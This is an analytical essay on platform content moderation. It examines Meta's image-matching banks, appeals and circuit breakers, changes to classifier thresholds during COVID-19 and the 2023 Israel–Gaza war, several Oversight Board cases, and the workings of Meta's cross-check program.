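In the second case, the automated system copied a human decision. Meta's Media Matching Service banks store images and videos that people have already judged. When a reviewer decides that an image belongs in a bank, the system converts it into a hash, a string of data that it compares with other images to find copies. Depending on the bank's settings, the system deletes a match, puts a warning screen over it or leaves it alone. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search posts already on the platform.

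The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group, noted in a comment to the Board that such a bank appears to hold previously identified content, not to detect new examples. The bank therefore doesn't estimate whether each new post breaks the policy, so no post is sent to a person because its score is uncertain. Once the image is in a deletion bank, the reviewer's decision works as a new rule to remove every copy.

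The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerns a cartoon that a Facebook user in Colombia posted as a comment in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. It resembled the crest of the national police, but showed three officers with batons kicking and beating a person on the ground. Its Spanish text included "Bolillo y Pata", or "Baton and Kick". Sixteen months later, Meta removed the comment because it matched an image in a bank of images associated with criminal organizations, where a reviewer had put the cartoon by mistake.

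The comment had been viewed three times, and nobody had reported it. In a queue ranked by expected views, it would have been close to last. Matching posts against a bank takes no reviewer time, so it can catch posts that no reviewer would get to.

To guard against bad entries, Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image was added to a bank under this policy. Suppose a reviewer wrongly condemns a permitted image 5% of the time, and the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. Both would then be wrong about one permitted image in 400. If each image has 1,000 copies, the bank would wrongly remove an average of 2.5 copies per permitted image, compared with 50 if a single reviewer judged each copy separately.

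The bank does far better on average, but its errors all fall on one of the 400 pictures, which loses all 1,000 of its copies. The reviewers' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, because whatever misleads one about a picture, such as violence under an official-looking crest, may well mislead the other.

### Two hundred and ten successful appeals

Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon, and reviewers sided with them in 210, or 98%. Reviewers judging one copy at a time were therefore wrong in about 2% of these appeals, while all of the bank's removals of the cartoon were wrong.

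The 210 successful appeals did not remove the cartoon from the bank because each appeal decided only whether one post should return. The system kept deleting other copies. To correct the bank, Meta relied on separate alerts, including one that detected banked images with many successful appeals. That alert went to an engineering team at about the time Meta removed the Colombian comment, but the company had still not reviewed the image a month later, when the Board raised the case. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told anyone responsible for deciding if the cartoon broke the rules, and Meta did not say when it would have acted.

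The company's reviewers had answered the policy question correctly 210 times, so it had the evidence it needed. But it had no dependable process for getting those answers to someone who would change the bank by a set deadline.

The case reached the Board only because a reviewer had made another mistake. The Colombian user's appeal was one of five, out of 215, that failed. Meta upheld the removal, this time under its policy on violence and incitement. If reviewers had decided all 215 appeals correctly, no user would have had a case to take to the Board, and the bank would have kept deleting the cartoon until someone at Meta dealt with the alert.

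Meta calculated how many copies the bank removed but barred the Board from publishing the number, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of the system. If one user in ten appealed, for example, there were 2,150 removals, and more than 1,900 people lost a post without appealing. The 210 successful appeals did not help the people who had never appealed, but after the Board selected the case, Meta reversed all the remaining removals and the penalties attached to them.

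A classifier is harder to repair because it has no single entry to delete. Meta could use the Brazilian post as one more training example and, under the promise about identical content, restore copies of the pink picture. Neither would help much with the next year's awareness posts, which would use different pictures. Meta had to change how its system detected the exception, and the system still made the same kind of error afterward.

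Meta had a more direct remedy for the banks. Its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that some teams already used and that Meta expected more teams to adopt. It pauses enforcement against a cluster of matching content after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is high enough. If it had been set to require five successful appeals and at least four successes for every failure, the cartoon would almost certainly have tripped it within the first ten appeals. Unlike the alert, which left the bank deleting copies until a person intervened, the circuit breaker stops the deletions first and then sends the content for review.

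Meta said that, for some established banks, it already identified items with many appeals within 48 hours. It also moves wrongly banked images into "ignore" banks, which protect later copies, so correct human decisions can spread as widely as wrong ones. But no single team ran all the banks, and the company committed only to gradual changes. It refused to publish the banks' error rates, arguing that the figures could confuse people without context and that a later step may resolve an earlier error. The cartoon case fits the second argument poorly, because the later step restored individual posts but left the cause of their removal in place.

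### Douek's case against relying on appeals

*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) explains why a moderation system can stay unchanged even when almost every appeal against it succeeds. Douek argues that most regulators and academics imagine moderation as a rough copy of the courts, in which a hierarchy of moderators applies written rules, like statutes, to one post after another. On that view, the natural way to make a platform accountable is to give users more rights to have their own cases reviewed.

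Douek objects that moderation at this scale and speed is not the sum of many separate judgments, because much of what happens to a post depends on decisions the company made earlier, "upstream of any individual case". In the two cases here, those decisions include who may add an image to a bank, whether the bank searches old posts, and how accurate a classifier must be before it removes anything by itself. An appeal can reverse the effect of such a decision on one post without anyone reviewing the decision itself. Douek calls the result "accountability theatre" and wants continuous oversight of the design choices instead.

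The cartoon fits this description closely. Reviewers made 215 decisions about the picture when one decision about the bank would have settled the matter, and a stronger right of appeal would only have led to more decisions about the picture. In the 2024 article, Douek adds that the Board tends to assume that more procedure makes a better system, without testing this or weighing the drawbacks.

### What a single case can reveal

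Kate Klonick, another legal scholar, agrees that moderation is a complex system but denies that earlier scholars had missed this. In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick (2023) objects to treating individual decisions and systemic reform as alternatives, because the decisions are parts of the system and nobody can understand the whole while getting the parts wrong. Klonick also worries that Douek's argument could undo procedural protections that users' advocates had fought for, and distrusts Douek's proposal to have a government agency oversee the process.

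The breast cancer case supports this reply more strongly than the general point about parts and wholes does. Facebook told the Board that it typically launched automated removals only when they were at least as accurate as human reviewers. A classifier can pass that test on average and still fail on every post that falls under a rare exception. If one in every 10,000 nudity removals is a breast cancer awareness post, and the classifier is wrong about all of them, those mistakes add only 0.01 percentage points to its error rate. An audit of 5,000 randomly chosen removals would have about a 61% chance of missing them all, although a user whose post is removed during Pink October notices at once.

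Complaints are a good way to find kinds of failure that nobody thought to measure, though they are a poor way to measure how often a system fails, because the people who complain are not a random sample. In another early case, the Board found that Facebook had lost track of an internal exception to one of its policies for three years. An accuracy audit could easily have missed this, since auditors who didn't know about the exception would have marked the wrongful removals as correct. Douek, who recounts the episode, is unimpressed and says that in such cases the Board acts as "a glorified auditor". Seeing that a company should not lose its own rules takes no expertise in free speech, but this error had still lasted three years.

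By 2024 the disagreement had narrowed. Douek credited the Board with moving from close readings of single posts to examining Meta's underlying systems, as in the police cartoon decision, and with using individual errors to identify wider breakdowns. Under that approach, an appeal can restore a post, and the people who run the system can learn from it that something is wrong. The second use depends on the circuit breaker, or on a team with the authority to act on an alert.

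It also depends on users appealing. For those who don't, the Board's proposed audit is the better protection, if it takes extra samples from removals where an exception is likely to apply, such as posts removed for nudity that mention cancer or surgery. A purely random sample would need about 30,000 removals for a 95% chance of including at least one of the awareness posts in the example above.

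## Two emergencies: YouTube in 2020 and Meta in October 2023

Meta's systems were running as usual when they wrongly removed the breast cancer post and the police cartoon. In two emergencies, platforms relied more on classifiers for millions of posts at once. YouTube sent reviewers home in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and let software remove more videos without human review. In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel, Meta lowered the scores at which its classifiers removed posts from the region. Both episodes are natural experiments, because an outside event changed a system that researchers could not have changed themselves. They are imperfect because the pandemic and the war also changed what people posted.

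### YouTube removes first and reviews later

Before the pandemic, YouTube's classifiers mostly flagged videos for people to judge. Reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). In mid-March 2020, YouTube announced that automated systems would start removing some videos without human review, and warned that some of those videos might not break the rules.

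YouTube later explained that it had considered two options. It could limit enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up. Or it could let the software remove flagged videos immediately, including many that a reviewer would have cleared. It chose the second. It went furthest on violent extremism and child safety, accepting lower accuracy to remove as much forbidden material as possible. Removals in these areas more than tripled and included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

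The totals below are from YouTube's quarterly reports, as given in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020), and the extremism figures are from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
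| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

To limit the damage to users, YouTube assigned extra staff to appeals. It also did not issue strikes, the penalties that count against a channel, for videos removed without human review unless it was highly confident that they broke the rules. The number of channels it removed stayed at about 2 million.

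The appeals figures show that wrongful removals increased, but not by how much. For every 1,000 videos removed, successful appeals rose from about 7 to 14, while unsuccessful ones fell from about 20 to 14. People whose videos did break the rules apparently appealed less often, perhaps because they had less to lose when a removal came without a strike. If people with harmless videos also became less likely to appeal, wrongful removals rose by more than the successful appeals suggest. The quarters also overlap slightly, because Google's *Transparency Report* counts appeals and reinstatements in the quarter they happen, even if the video was removed in an earlier one.

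The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of removals, which is roughly the minimum error rate. The 50% success rate of appeals can't be applied to the other 11 million videos to estimate their error rate, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

In *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation*, Low (2020) reprinted a Financial Times interview with Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer. Mohan said that more than half of the 11 million videos had come down before anyone watched them, and over 80% before they had ten views, and called this "the power of machines". But according to YouTube (2025), 64.7% of the videos removed in the last quarter of 2019, when reviewers were still at work, had no views, as did 80.5% of those removed in the spring of 2019. "More than half" could mean any share above 50%, so it is not evidence that removals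 became faster.

It is also unclear whether fewer harmful videos got through. YouTube measures this with the Violative View Rate, the share of views that go to videos that break the rules, which it estimates by sending a sample of videos to reviewers. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* puts the rate at 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, down more than 70% from the same quarter of 2017. Because that fall spans three years, it is weak evidence about the effect of a change made in the spring of 2020.

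By September 2020 YouTube was gradually bringing reviewers back. Mohan said the software could identify potentially harmful videos but was often not so good at deciding which to remove. In April 2021 YouTube (2021) announced it would continue to rely more on technology because infections were rising in some parts of the world.

### Facebook loses reviewers it cannot replace

Facebook sent its reviewers home in the same month, and the effect varied by policy. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) reports that the number of posts Facebook acted on for hate speech rose from 9.6 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 22.5 million in the second. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, credited better automation in several languages. Over the same period, the number of posts it acted on for suicide and self-injury fell from 1.7 million to 911,000.

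Rosen explained the fall on a call with reporters, recorded in Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020). Material about self-harm is often so graphic that people cannot review it at home around their families, so Facebook began bringing a few reviewers back to its offices. The loss of human review also affected automated enforcement, because matching software can remove copies of an image only after a reviewer has judged the first one.

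Tubefilter described YouTube as erring toward removing too much content and Facebook as erring toward removing too little. That description fits Facebook's handling of self-harm content but not hate speech, where its enforcement more than doubled. Facebook removed more in categories where it had automation it was prepared to use and less in those where it depended on human reviewers.

The loss of reviewers doesn't explain the whole decline in the number of self-harm posts Facebook acted on. Facebook had acted on 5 million such posts in the last quarter of 2019, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020), so most of the fall came in the first quarter of 2020. The reviewers didn't go home until March. At the earlier pace, Facebook would have acted on about 3.3 million posts in January and February, almost twice its actual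 total for the whole quarter.

Instagram's actions on suicide and self-injury rose from 277,400 in the second quarter to 1.3 million in the third, according to *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020). Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) gives two reasons for the rise other than the return of reviewers. Facebook had broadened its rule on graphic self-injury, and it had counted some of the spring's self-injury posts as violent and graphic content, an error it discovered after regaining some review capacity in early September. Some of the enforcement that seemed to be missing had therefore taken place under another rule.

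The shortage of reviewers also made errors harder to measure. Facebook could not estimate how often users saw adult nudity or violent and graphic content in the second quarter, and it could not always offer appeals. Users could still register disagreement. Facebook looked at these responses in aggregate for signs of a problem and restored some posts, but it did not promise to review each one.

On the call, a reporter from Les Echos asked whether hate speech removals had risen because people were at home and posting more of it. Rosen attributed the rise to automation. Regular estimates of how often users saw hate speech would have helped to test this, but Facebook's first worldwide estimate, 0.10% to 0.11% of views, was for the third quarter. YouTube's removals could also have risen because people uploaded more forbidden videos.

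### What a lower threshold does

An invented example shows what a change of threshold does when the posts themselves stay the same. A platform receives a million posts a day, of which 40,000 break its rules. Its classifier is well calibrated, and the scores are distributed like this:

| Score | Posts | Break the rules | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 10,000 | 9,800 | 200 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
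| 0.60 to 0.80 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Below 0.60 | 970,000 | 14,200 | 955,800 |

The platform removes everything at or above the threshold and leaves the rest up. Suppose that users appeal 20% of wrongful removals and 2% of justified ones, and that a person decides every appeal correctly.

| Threshold | Removed | False positives | False negatives | Appeals | Appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
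| 0.95 | 10,000 | 200 | 30,200 | 236 | 17% |
| 0.80 | 20,000 | 1,200 | 21,200 | 616 | 39% |
| 0.60 | 30,000 | 4,200 | 14,200 | 1,356 | 62% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.60 cuts false negatives by more than half and triples removals, but it multiplies false positives by 21 and appeals by almost six. The trade-off also worsens as the threshold falls. The platform catches nine more violations for each additional permitted post it removes when the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.80, but just over two when it drops from 0.80 to 0.60.

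When a platform starts to remove videos that it is less sure about, the share of successful appeals rises even if the classifier hasn't changed. YouTube's jump from 25% to 50% would therefore be expected and isn't a sign that its software got worse.

The example also shows why a platform short of reviewers would accept this. If people had previously reviewed the 20,000 posts a day with scores between 0.60 and 0.95, automatic removal eliminates those reviews and adds only 1,120 appeals. But it takes down 4,000 permitted posts that the reviewers would have kept. Appeals restore 800, and the other 3,200 stay down.

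### Meta's thresholds after October 7

The Wall Street Journal obtained figures for one of Meta's changes in October 2023, to the filter that hides hateful comments. Meta normally hid a comment only if its system was 80% certain that it broke the rules, according to a letter Senator Elizabeth Warren sent the company, which cites the newspaper. After the attack, Meta lowered this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories.

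Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which also draws on the Journal, reports that the 40% setting worked well in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but that violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian areas. A Meta spokesperson said the figure was lower there because more of the comments broke the rules.

That explanation is weaker than it sounds, because if scores are calibrated in each place, a comment that scores 0.30 is as likely to break the rules in Ramallah as in Haifa, however many hateful comments people post in each city. Different thresholds could still make sense if Meta wanted to limit the total number of hateful comments in each place, but then it would treat equally doubtful comments differently depending on where they came from. Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world, and employees objected in an internal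 forum for Muslim staff.

The scores may not have been calibrated, either. Meta's tools had trouble with the Palestinian dialect of Arabic and in some cases lacked enough Hebrew data to work well, the Journal reported in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner et al., 2023). If the classifier scored hateful comments in the dialect too low, a lower threshold would catch more of them. But a classifier that handles a dialect poorly also gives similar scores to hateful and harmless comments, so lowering the threshold would also hide many harmless ones.

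Meta also lowered its thresholds for removing posts, but the figures are not public. The change covered violent and graphic content, hate speech, violence and incitement, and bullying and harassment in posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages. Meta had not reversed it by December 11. The company told the Oversight Board that it was putting safety first, and the Board noted that the change made mistaken removals more likely.

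We don't know how many more there were. UPI (2023) reported that Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 pieces of content in the three days after the attack, a daily rate over seven times that of the previous two months. That number would have risen even under the old thresholds, because more graphic footage was arriving. The footage may also have made the classifier less reliable, because many war videos look like forbidden gore but people share them as news or evidence.

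For the same reason, neither emergency can show how many errors the new settings caused, or how many the missing reviewers would have prevented. Finding out would require running the same posts through the old and new systems and having people judge a sample of the posts where the results differed.

### The hospital video

PBS's *Meta's Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos* notes that the Oversight Board examined two removals from this period in its first expedited decisions, which took 12 days instead of the usual 90. The Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* concerns a video posted on Instagram in the second week of November. It showed injured and apparently dead people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza City, with a caption condemning the attack. A classifier removed the video under the policy on violent and graphic content, without human review.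 The user appealed, and the system rejected the appeal, again without human review, because the classifier's confidence score for a violation was high.

An appeal of this kind offers little protection, because whatever misled the classifier the first time is likely to mislead it again.

After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the video and decided it should have stayed up. The rule banned videos of people with visible internal organs outside medical settings, and Meta could not tell whether any organs were visible. The company called the case borderline, although its classifier's confidence had been high. Meta said that even if organs had been visible, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness.

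The Board agreed, and found that the case showed the danger of too little human oversight in a crisis. But a front-line reviewer might also have removed the video. Although the policy's stated purpose allowed graphic material that raised awareness of war and human rights abuses, the specific rule on internal organs made no such exception, and Meta told reviewers to apply its bans as written. A reviewer who thought organs were visible would have had to remove the video. The case may therefore have been an exception conflict.

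The lower threshold may not have caused the removal. The Board said only that it "may have" made the problem worse. If the score was high enough for the appeal to be rejected, it may also have been high enough for removal under the old threshold.

### The hostage video

In the second case, the software applied the rule correctly. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* concerns a Facebook video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her as they take her away on a motorbike. A user posted it about a week after the attack and urged people to watch it to understand what had happened. Meta banned footage showing the moment of a designated terrorist attack on visible victims, even when shared to condemn the attack. Meta had added a copy of the video to a matching bank, and its automated systems removed the post.

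The Board found that the removal followed the policy of the time and that the policy was justified in the first days, when Hamas was broadcasting videos of hostages and the ban protected the hostages' dignity. But people soon began sharing such footage for other reasons. Families, including that of the woman in this video, used it to campaign for the hostages' release, and others used it to answer people who denied the attacks. Even accurate matching against the bank could not detect this change, so someone at Meta had to notice it and revise the rule.

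Meta restored each video only after the Board selected the case. It put both videos behind warning screens, hid them from users under 18 and stopped recommending them to adults. The Board approved the warning screens but held that excluding the videos from recommendations was a disproportionate restriction on freedom of expression. Adults can still choose whether to watch a video behind a warning screen, but fewer of them get that choice if Meta doesn't recommend it. The Board wanted Meta to be able to use one measure without the other, especially in a crisis.

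Meta had withheld strikes for removals based on the matching banks. The Board said this helped but was not enough, because users still could not share information about possible war crimes. It accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but it did not accept that Meta should err toward removing graphic posts that raise awareness of such crimes. Such restrictions can even keep people in a war zone from getting information they need to stay safe.

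Meta introduced an exception to its ban on hostage videos in stages. Around October 20 it began allowing the videos, behind a warning screen, when people shared them to condemn the attack, raise awareness, report news or call for the hostages' release. At first the exception applied only to accounts in Meta's cross-check program, because the company was unsure whether it had enough reviewers to handle everyone else's posts. Meta extended it to all users on November 16, but only for new posts, so it still did not cover the user's October video. Meta did not announce the change until December 5.

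The Board thought a gradual start was reasonable but that Meta took too long. It also objected to the choice of accounts. Meta had described cross-check as a way to prevent mistakes in applying its rules, but for almost four weeks it used the program to give selected users a more permissive rule than everyone else.

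## How Meta's cross-check program worked

The accounts that could share hostage videos almost four weeks before other users belonged to cross-check, a program that Facebook started in 2013 to prevent false positives. When a classifier or reviewer flagged a post from one of these accounts as breaking the rules, Facebook postponed the penalty until someone else had checked the decision. The program did nothing about false negatives, since unflagged posts never entered it.

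*Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), by Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, gives activists raising awareness of violence and journalists in conflict zones as examples of the users cross-check was meant to protect. The program also had a commercial purpose. Facebook told the Oversight Board that cross-check helped it manage relations with business partners, and Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* includes high-value advertisers among the listed accounts, "to protect revenue".

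Such a program will leave some violating posts up longer to avoid removing permitted ones. Meta told the Oversight Board that it generally considered preventing false positives more important than limiting views of violating posts, and gave "the perception of censorship" as the reason. That reason also applies to correct removals, which can look like censorship too. For posts from Israel and Gaza in October 2023, however, Meta accepted more wrongful removals in order to limit violating content.

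### Origins and disclosure

From 2013, teams at Facebook compiled lists of accounts, pages and groups for which they thought a moderation mistake would be especially risky. They considered the type of account (such as an elected official, a journalist or a major business partner), its subject matter and its number of followers. Until September 2020, most employees could add an account to the lists. By 2020 the program covered 5.8 million users, according to internal documents described in *Facebook created secret elite tier of users* (Marcus, 2021).

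Some listed users could also avoid a strike by deleting a post themselves. Facebook warned them that the post might break the rules and gave them 12 to 48 hours to take it down. It said it still removed high-severity violations immediately. Facebook ended this arrangement in May 2021 because of "equity and legitimacy concerns".

Facebook said in a 2018 blog post that cross-check did not protect anything from removal and only made sure that the company's decisions were correct. But a confidential internal review in 2019 called the practice "not publicly defensible" and said of the listed users that "these people can violate our standards without any consequences", as Marcus reports.

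The Oversight Board learned of the program in 2021, when it was deciding whether Facebook was right to suspend Donald Trump. Facebook left cross-check out of its referral and mentioned it only after the Board asked whether Trump's account had gone through ordinary moderation. Facebook then said the program applied to a "small number of decisions", a phrase it later admitted it should not have used, according to the Oversight Board (2021).

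The Wall Street Journal published its report on the internal documents on September 13, 2021. Three weeks later, Frances Haugen, who had worked in Facebook's civic integrity group, appeared on *60 Minutes* as the whistleblower (Bauder and Liedtke, 2021, *Whistleblower says Facebook routinely chose ‘profit over safety’*). Her complaints to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, summarized in *Like. Share. Repost. Harm?*, included unequal enforcement through cross-check. She also said that Facebook had repeatedly lied to the Oversight Board, according to The Independent's *Facebook ‘repeatedly lied’ to Oversight Board about secret VIP list*. The Board itself said, more mildly, that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming".

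Facebook spokesperson Andy Stone replied that there were not "two systems of justice", only an attempted safeguard against mistakes, as quoted in The Independent's *Facebook defends system exempting ‘elite’ tier including politicians and celebrities*. The company then asked the Board to review the program. The Board sent 74 questions, and Meta answered 58 of them in full. The Board published a critical opinion in December 2022. Most of what outsiders know about cross-check comes from those answers and the company's request.

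The cross-check lists shrank from a reported 5.8 million entries in 2020 to about a tenth of that by October 2021. Facebook counted about 550,000 listed users and entities on October 1, and Meta gives about 660,000 for October 16, explaining that the number changes regularly.

### A flagged post from a listed account

Suppose a television presenter posts the earlier joke, "Sam, spoil the finale and I'm coming to your flat on Friday with a frying pan", and Meta still uses the four-part test for threats. The post contains all four details, so a classifier flags it for removal. If the presenter is on one of Meta's lists, the post goes to list-based review. Meta called this Early Response Secondary Review and had renamed it Sensitive Entity Secondary Review by November 2024.

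The presenter would fit Meta's category for media organizations, businesses, communities, creators and advertisers. The other categories covered government and civic accounts, accounts involved in significant world events, accounts that Meta had often penalized by mistake, accounts that posed a legal risk, and accounts whose content was already under review. According to the Oversight Board, Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to deal with the consequences of a mistake. Most listings expired after a year, but listings for government and civic accounts had no default expiry. After September 2020, only designated employees could add accounts, though each could do so without a second approval.

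The presenter's post could go through five reviews before Meta penalized it:

| Review | Who decides | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A classifier or an ordinary reviewer | Flag the post |
| 2 | Regional Market Team, with knowledge of the language and region | Leave the post up or pass it on |
| 3 | Early Response Team, with more policy expertise | Leave it up, penalize it or pass it on |
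| 4 | Early Response Team with policy experts and public policy, communications and legal staff | Leave it up, penalize it or pass it on |
| 5 | Company leadership | Leave it up or penalize it |

A Market Team reviewer may see at once that the post is a joke. But the post fails the written test, and this reviewer can't apply the "spirit of the policy" allowance. The post then goes to the Early Response Team, which can apply the allowance and leave it up. List-based review can therefore resolve an exception conflict.

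But that reviewer may not understand the post. The Early Response Team had no language or regional expertise and relied on the Market Team's translations and notes. If the presenter had written in Portuguese, the result could have depended on whether the Market Team, which could not apply the exception, had explained the joke to a reviewer who could.

The fourth and fifth reviews were for unusual cases. The Early Response Team could call in other departments if a post was at the very edge of a policy, posed a significant risk to the company or the community, or caused disagreement inside Meta. In rare cases, such as when a decision was urgent or carried a serious legal or safety risk, the team went straight to senior leadership.

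The post stayed up throughout this process, and people could like and share it. However, the specialized teams that handled government requests could remove a listed account's post immediately. Some formats, such as reels and podcasts, were not eligible for cross-check.

The process ended as soon as any reviewer found no violation, but a reviewer who found one could only send the post to the next stage, at least until it reached the Early Response Team. To see how this affects errors, suppose that each reviewer after the first flag gets 10% of posts wrong, independently of the others.

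| Procedure after the flag | Permitted posts penalized | Violating posts left up |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, either of whom can clear the post | 1% | 19% |
| Four reviewers, any of whom can clear the post | 0.01% | 34% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Adding reviewers makes the system more accurate for permitted posts and less accurate for violating ones. Assuming that reviewers judge independently overstates both effects, especially when one team works from another's notes. Meta used majority votes in a separate system, Dynamic Multi Review, but for cross-check it chose a rule that fits its preference for under-enforcement. In its own research, Meta identified "incorrect overturns" and delay as the two reasons that cross-check exposed users to violating posts.

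### A flagged post from anyone else

If the joke's author is not on a list, the post can still enter cross-check through content-based review, which Meta called General Secondary Review. Meta introduced it for some users in 2021 and for everyone by early 2022. As soon as a classifier or a reviewer flags a post, an algorithm called the cross-check ranker assesses five factors:

- how sensitive or widely discussed the topic is;
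- how severe the penalty would be;
- how likely the flag is to be a false positive;
- how many people the post is likely to reach;
- how sensitive the account is.

The Oversight Board said the first and last factors had the most weight, and account sensitivity came largely from the lists. A flag on a post about a television finale could therefore rank below a flag on a celebrity's opinion about an election, even if the first flag was almost certainly wrong and the second was more likely to be correct.

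To set the ranker's priorities, Facebook interviewed fourteen employees from its operations, policy and product teams about the risks of over-enforcement. It left out users because, it said, enforcement was difficult to explain to outsiders. The employees thought mistakes were riskiest when they could make Facebook appear to be deliberately limiting free expression.

The ranker is unlikely to select the frying-pan joke, because the topic is minor, the account is obscure and the post does break the written rule. If it does, Meta suspends the penalty and queues the post for the Market Team. That team has to review posts from listed accounts first. It reviews other posts in whatever time is left, though Meta sometimes sends some of them to outsourced reviewers instead.

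If a Market Team reviewer found all four details in a post, that decision was usually final and Meta removed the post. The Early Response Team took such cases only if it had time after reviewing posts from listed accounts. Most content-based cases never reached that team, so an ordinary user whose post was selected got a second review, but seldom from someone who could apply an exception.

The 0.01% of flagged content that reached reviewers with full powers probably amounted to fewer than 10,000 posts a day, at least in 2021. That October, Facebook said that cross-check as a whole handled "several thousand" jobs a day, most of them content-based, and put the daily total of flagged content in the "millions".

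### When reviewers run out of time

The two kinds of review had opposite defaults when there were not enough reviewers. A post from a listed account stayed up until the Early Response Team could decide, however long that took. A post in the content-based queue waited between two and four days. While it waited, the ranker kept adding newer posts with higher priority. If nobody had reviewed the post by the end of that period, it "timed out" and Meta applied the original penalty.

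Most of the posts that people reviewed turned out to be allowed. Meta told the Oversight Board that the overturn rate for content-based review was about 80% in February 2022 and about 70% from March to May. These rates don't apply to Meta's enforcement in general, because the ranker selected posts partly for the likelihood that the flag was wrong.

Suppose that 1,000 posts enter the content-based queue, 400 time out and the overturn rate is 75%. Reviewers check the other 600, leave 450 up and confirm the penalty on 150. If the unreviewed posts are similar, 300 of the 400 are also allowed, and Meta penalizes them anyway. Had the same 400 posts come from listed accounts, the result would have been the reverse:

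| 400 posts without a second review | Permitted posts penalized | Violating posts still up |
|---|---|---|
| Content-based review, after the timeout | 300 | 0 |
| List-based review, while they wait | 0 | 100 |

The 40% timeout share is invented, and the estimate of 300 is probably too high. The ranker gives some weight to the likelihood of a false positive, so the posts reviewed first should include more mistakes than those left at the end. If only half of the timed-out posts were allowed under the policy, Meta would wrongly penalize 200. But the difference in error rates could be small, since topic and account mattered more to the ranking. Posts also time out because a region has too few reviewers, and if the classifiers handle its languages badly, wrong flags may be just as common among the posts that nobody checks. Meta could have measured the error rate by having people review a random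 sample of timed-out posts.

A timeout also did little to limit how many people saw the violating posts. The 100 in the example stayed up for two to four days, and Meta told the Board that posts get most of their views when they are new.

Both queues drew on the same Market Teams, so prioritizing listed accounts left less review time for everyone else. For example, a Market Team might have time for 100 more reviews on either queue, with an overturn rate of 30% for listed posts and 75% for the others. If Meta would otherwise penalize all the posts, reviewing the listed ones would save 30 permitted posts, while reviewing the others would save 75. The priority would make sense if the overturn rate for listed posts were 90%. Meta reported both 30% and 90% for listed accounts, for different periods within a single year, but gave them the same priority in all those periods.

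### How long listed posts stayed up

Meta's target for the Market Team's review was 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the suspected violation. A final decision on a post from a listed account took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for content from users in the United States and about 17 days for Afghanistan and Syria, according to Meta's figures for March 2021 to February 2022. The longest any post stayed in the queue was 222 days.

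The target covers one review and the averages cover the whole process, so the two are not directly comparable. A few very long waits can also raise an average without changing the typical wait. Meta said that the posts that waited longest were of low severity because it reviewed more serious suspected violations first, such as hate speech before spam. But it judged severity by the rule the post was found to have broken in the first review, so a threat that a classifier mislabeled as spam would get the same low priority as spam.

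The harm from the delay depends on the overturn rate. At 90%, 100 of every 1,000 delayed posts break the rules, and cross-check prevents 900 wrongful penalties. At 30%, it prevents 300 wrongful penalties, and 700 violating posts stay up during the days when they get most of their views. Meta called the overturn rate "the efficacy rate of the cross-check system" and wanted it to be high. It told the Oversight Board that a rate of zero would mean it was "cross-checking the wrong content".

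The overturn rate is a seriously flawed measure of efficacy because it counts mistaken reversals as successes. In the earlier example, two reviewers each get 10% of posts wrong. Even if every flagged post broke the rules, they would overturn 19% of the flags, and four such reviewers would overturn 34%, which is more than the lowest rate Meta reported for listed accounts. To know how much of a 30% overturn rate comes from correct reversals, Meta would have to check a sample of the final decisions.

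### Technical corrections

Cross-check delayed enforcement, but a separate mechanism prevented it. Meta called this mechanism a technical correction, and press reports called it whitelisting. Each correction automatically blocked one kind of enforcement against one account. If an account had a correction for spam, for example, Meta's systems could flag its posts as spam without any effect, but they could still remove its posts for hate speech.

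Meta's systems first checked whether a correction applied. If none did, they checked whether the account was on a list, and then whether the ranker had selected the post. A correction cleared a post without any human decision about its content, but a post from a listed account was safe from removal only after someone had reviewed it at least once.

A narrow correction can be sensible. For example, a large shop's page may post hundreds of product photos in an hour, which a classifier may flag as spam, and reviewing each flag would waste time. Meta said corrections were for accounts "highly unlikely" to violate the policy in question, and that it used them mainly for spam, inauthentic behavior and impersonation.

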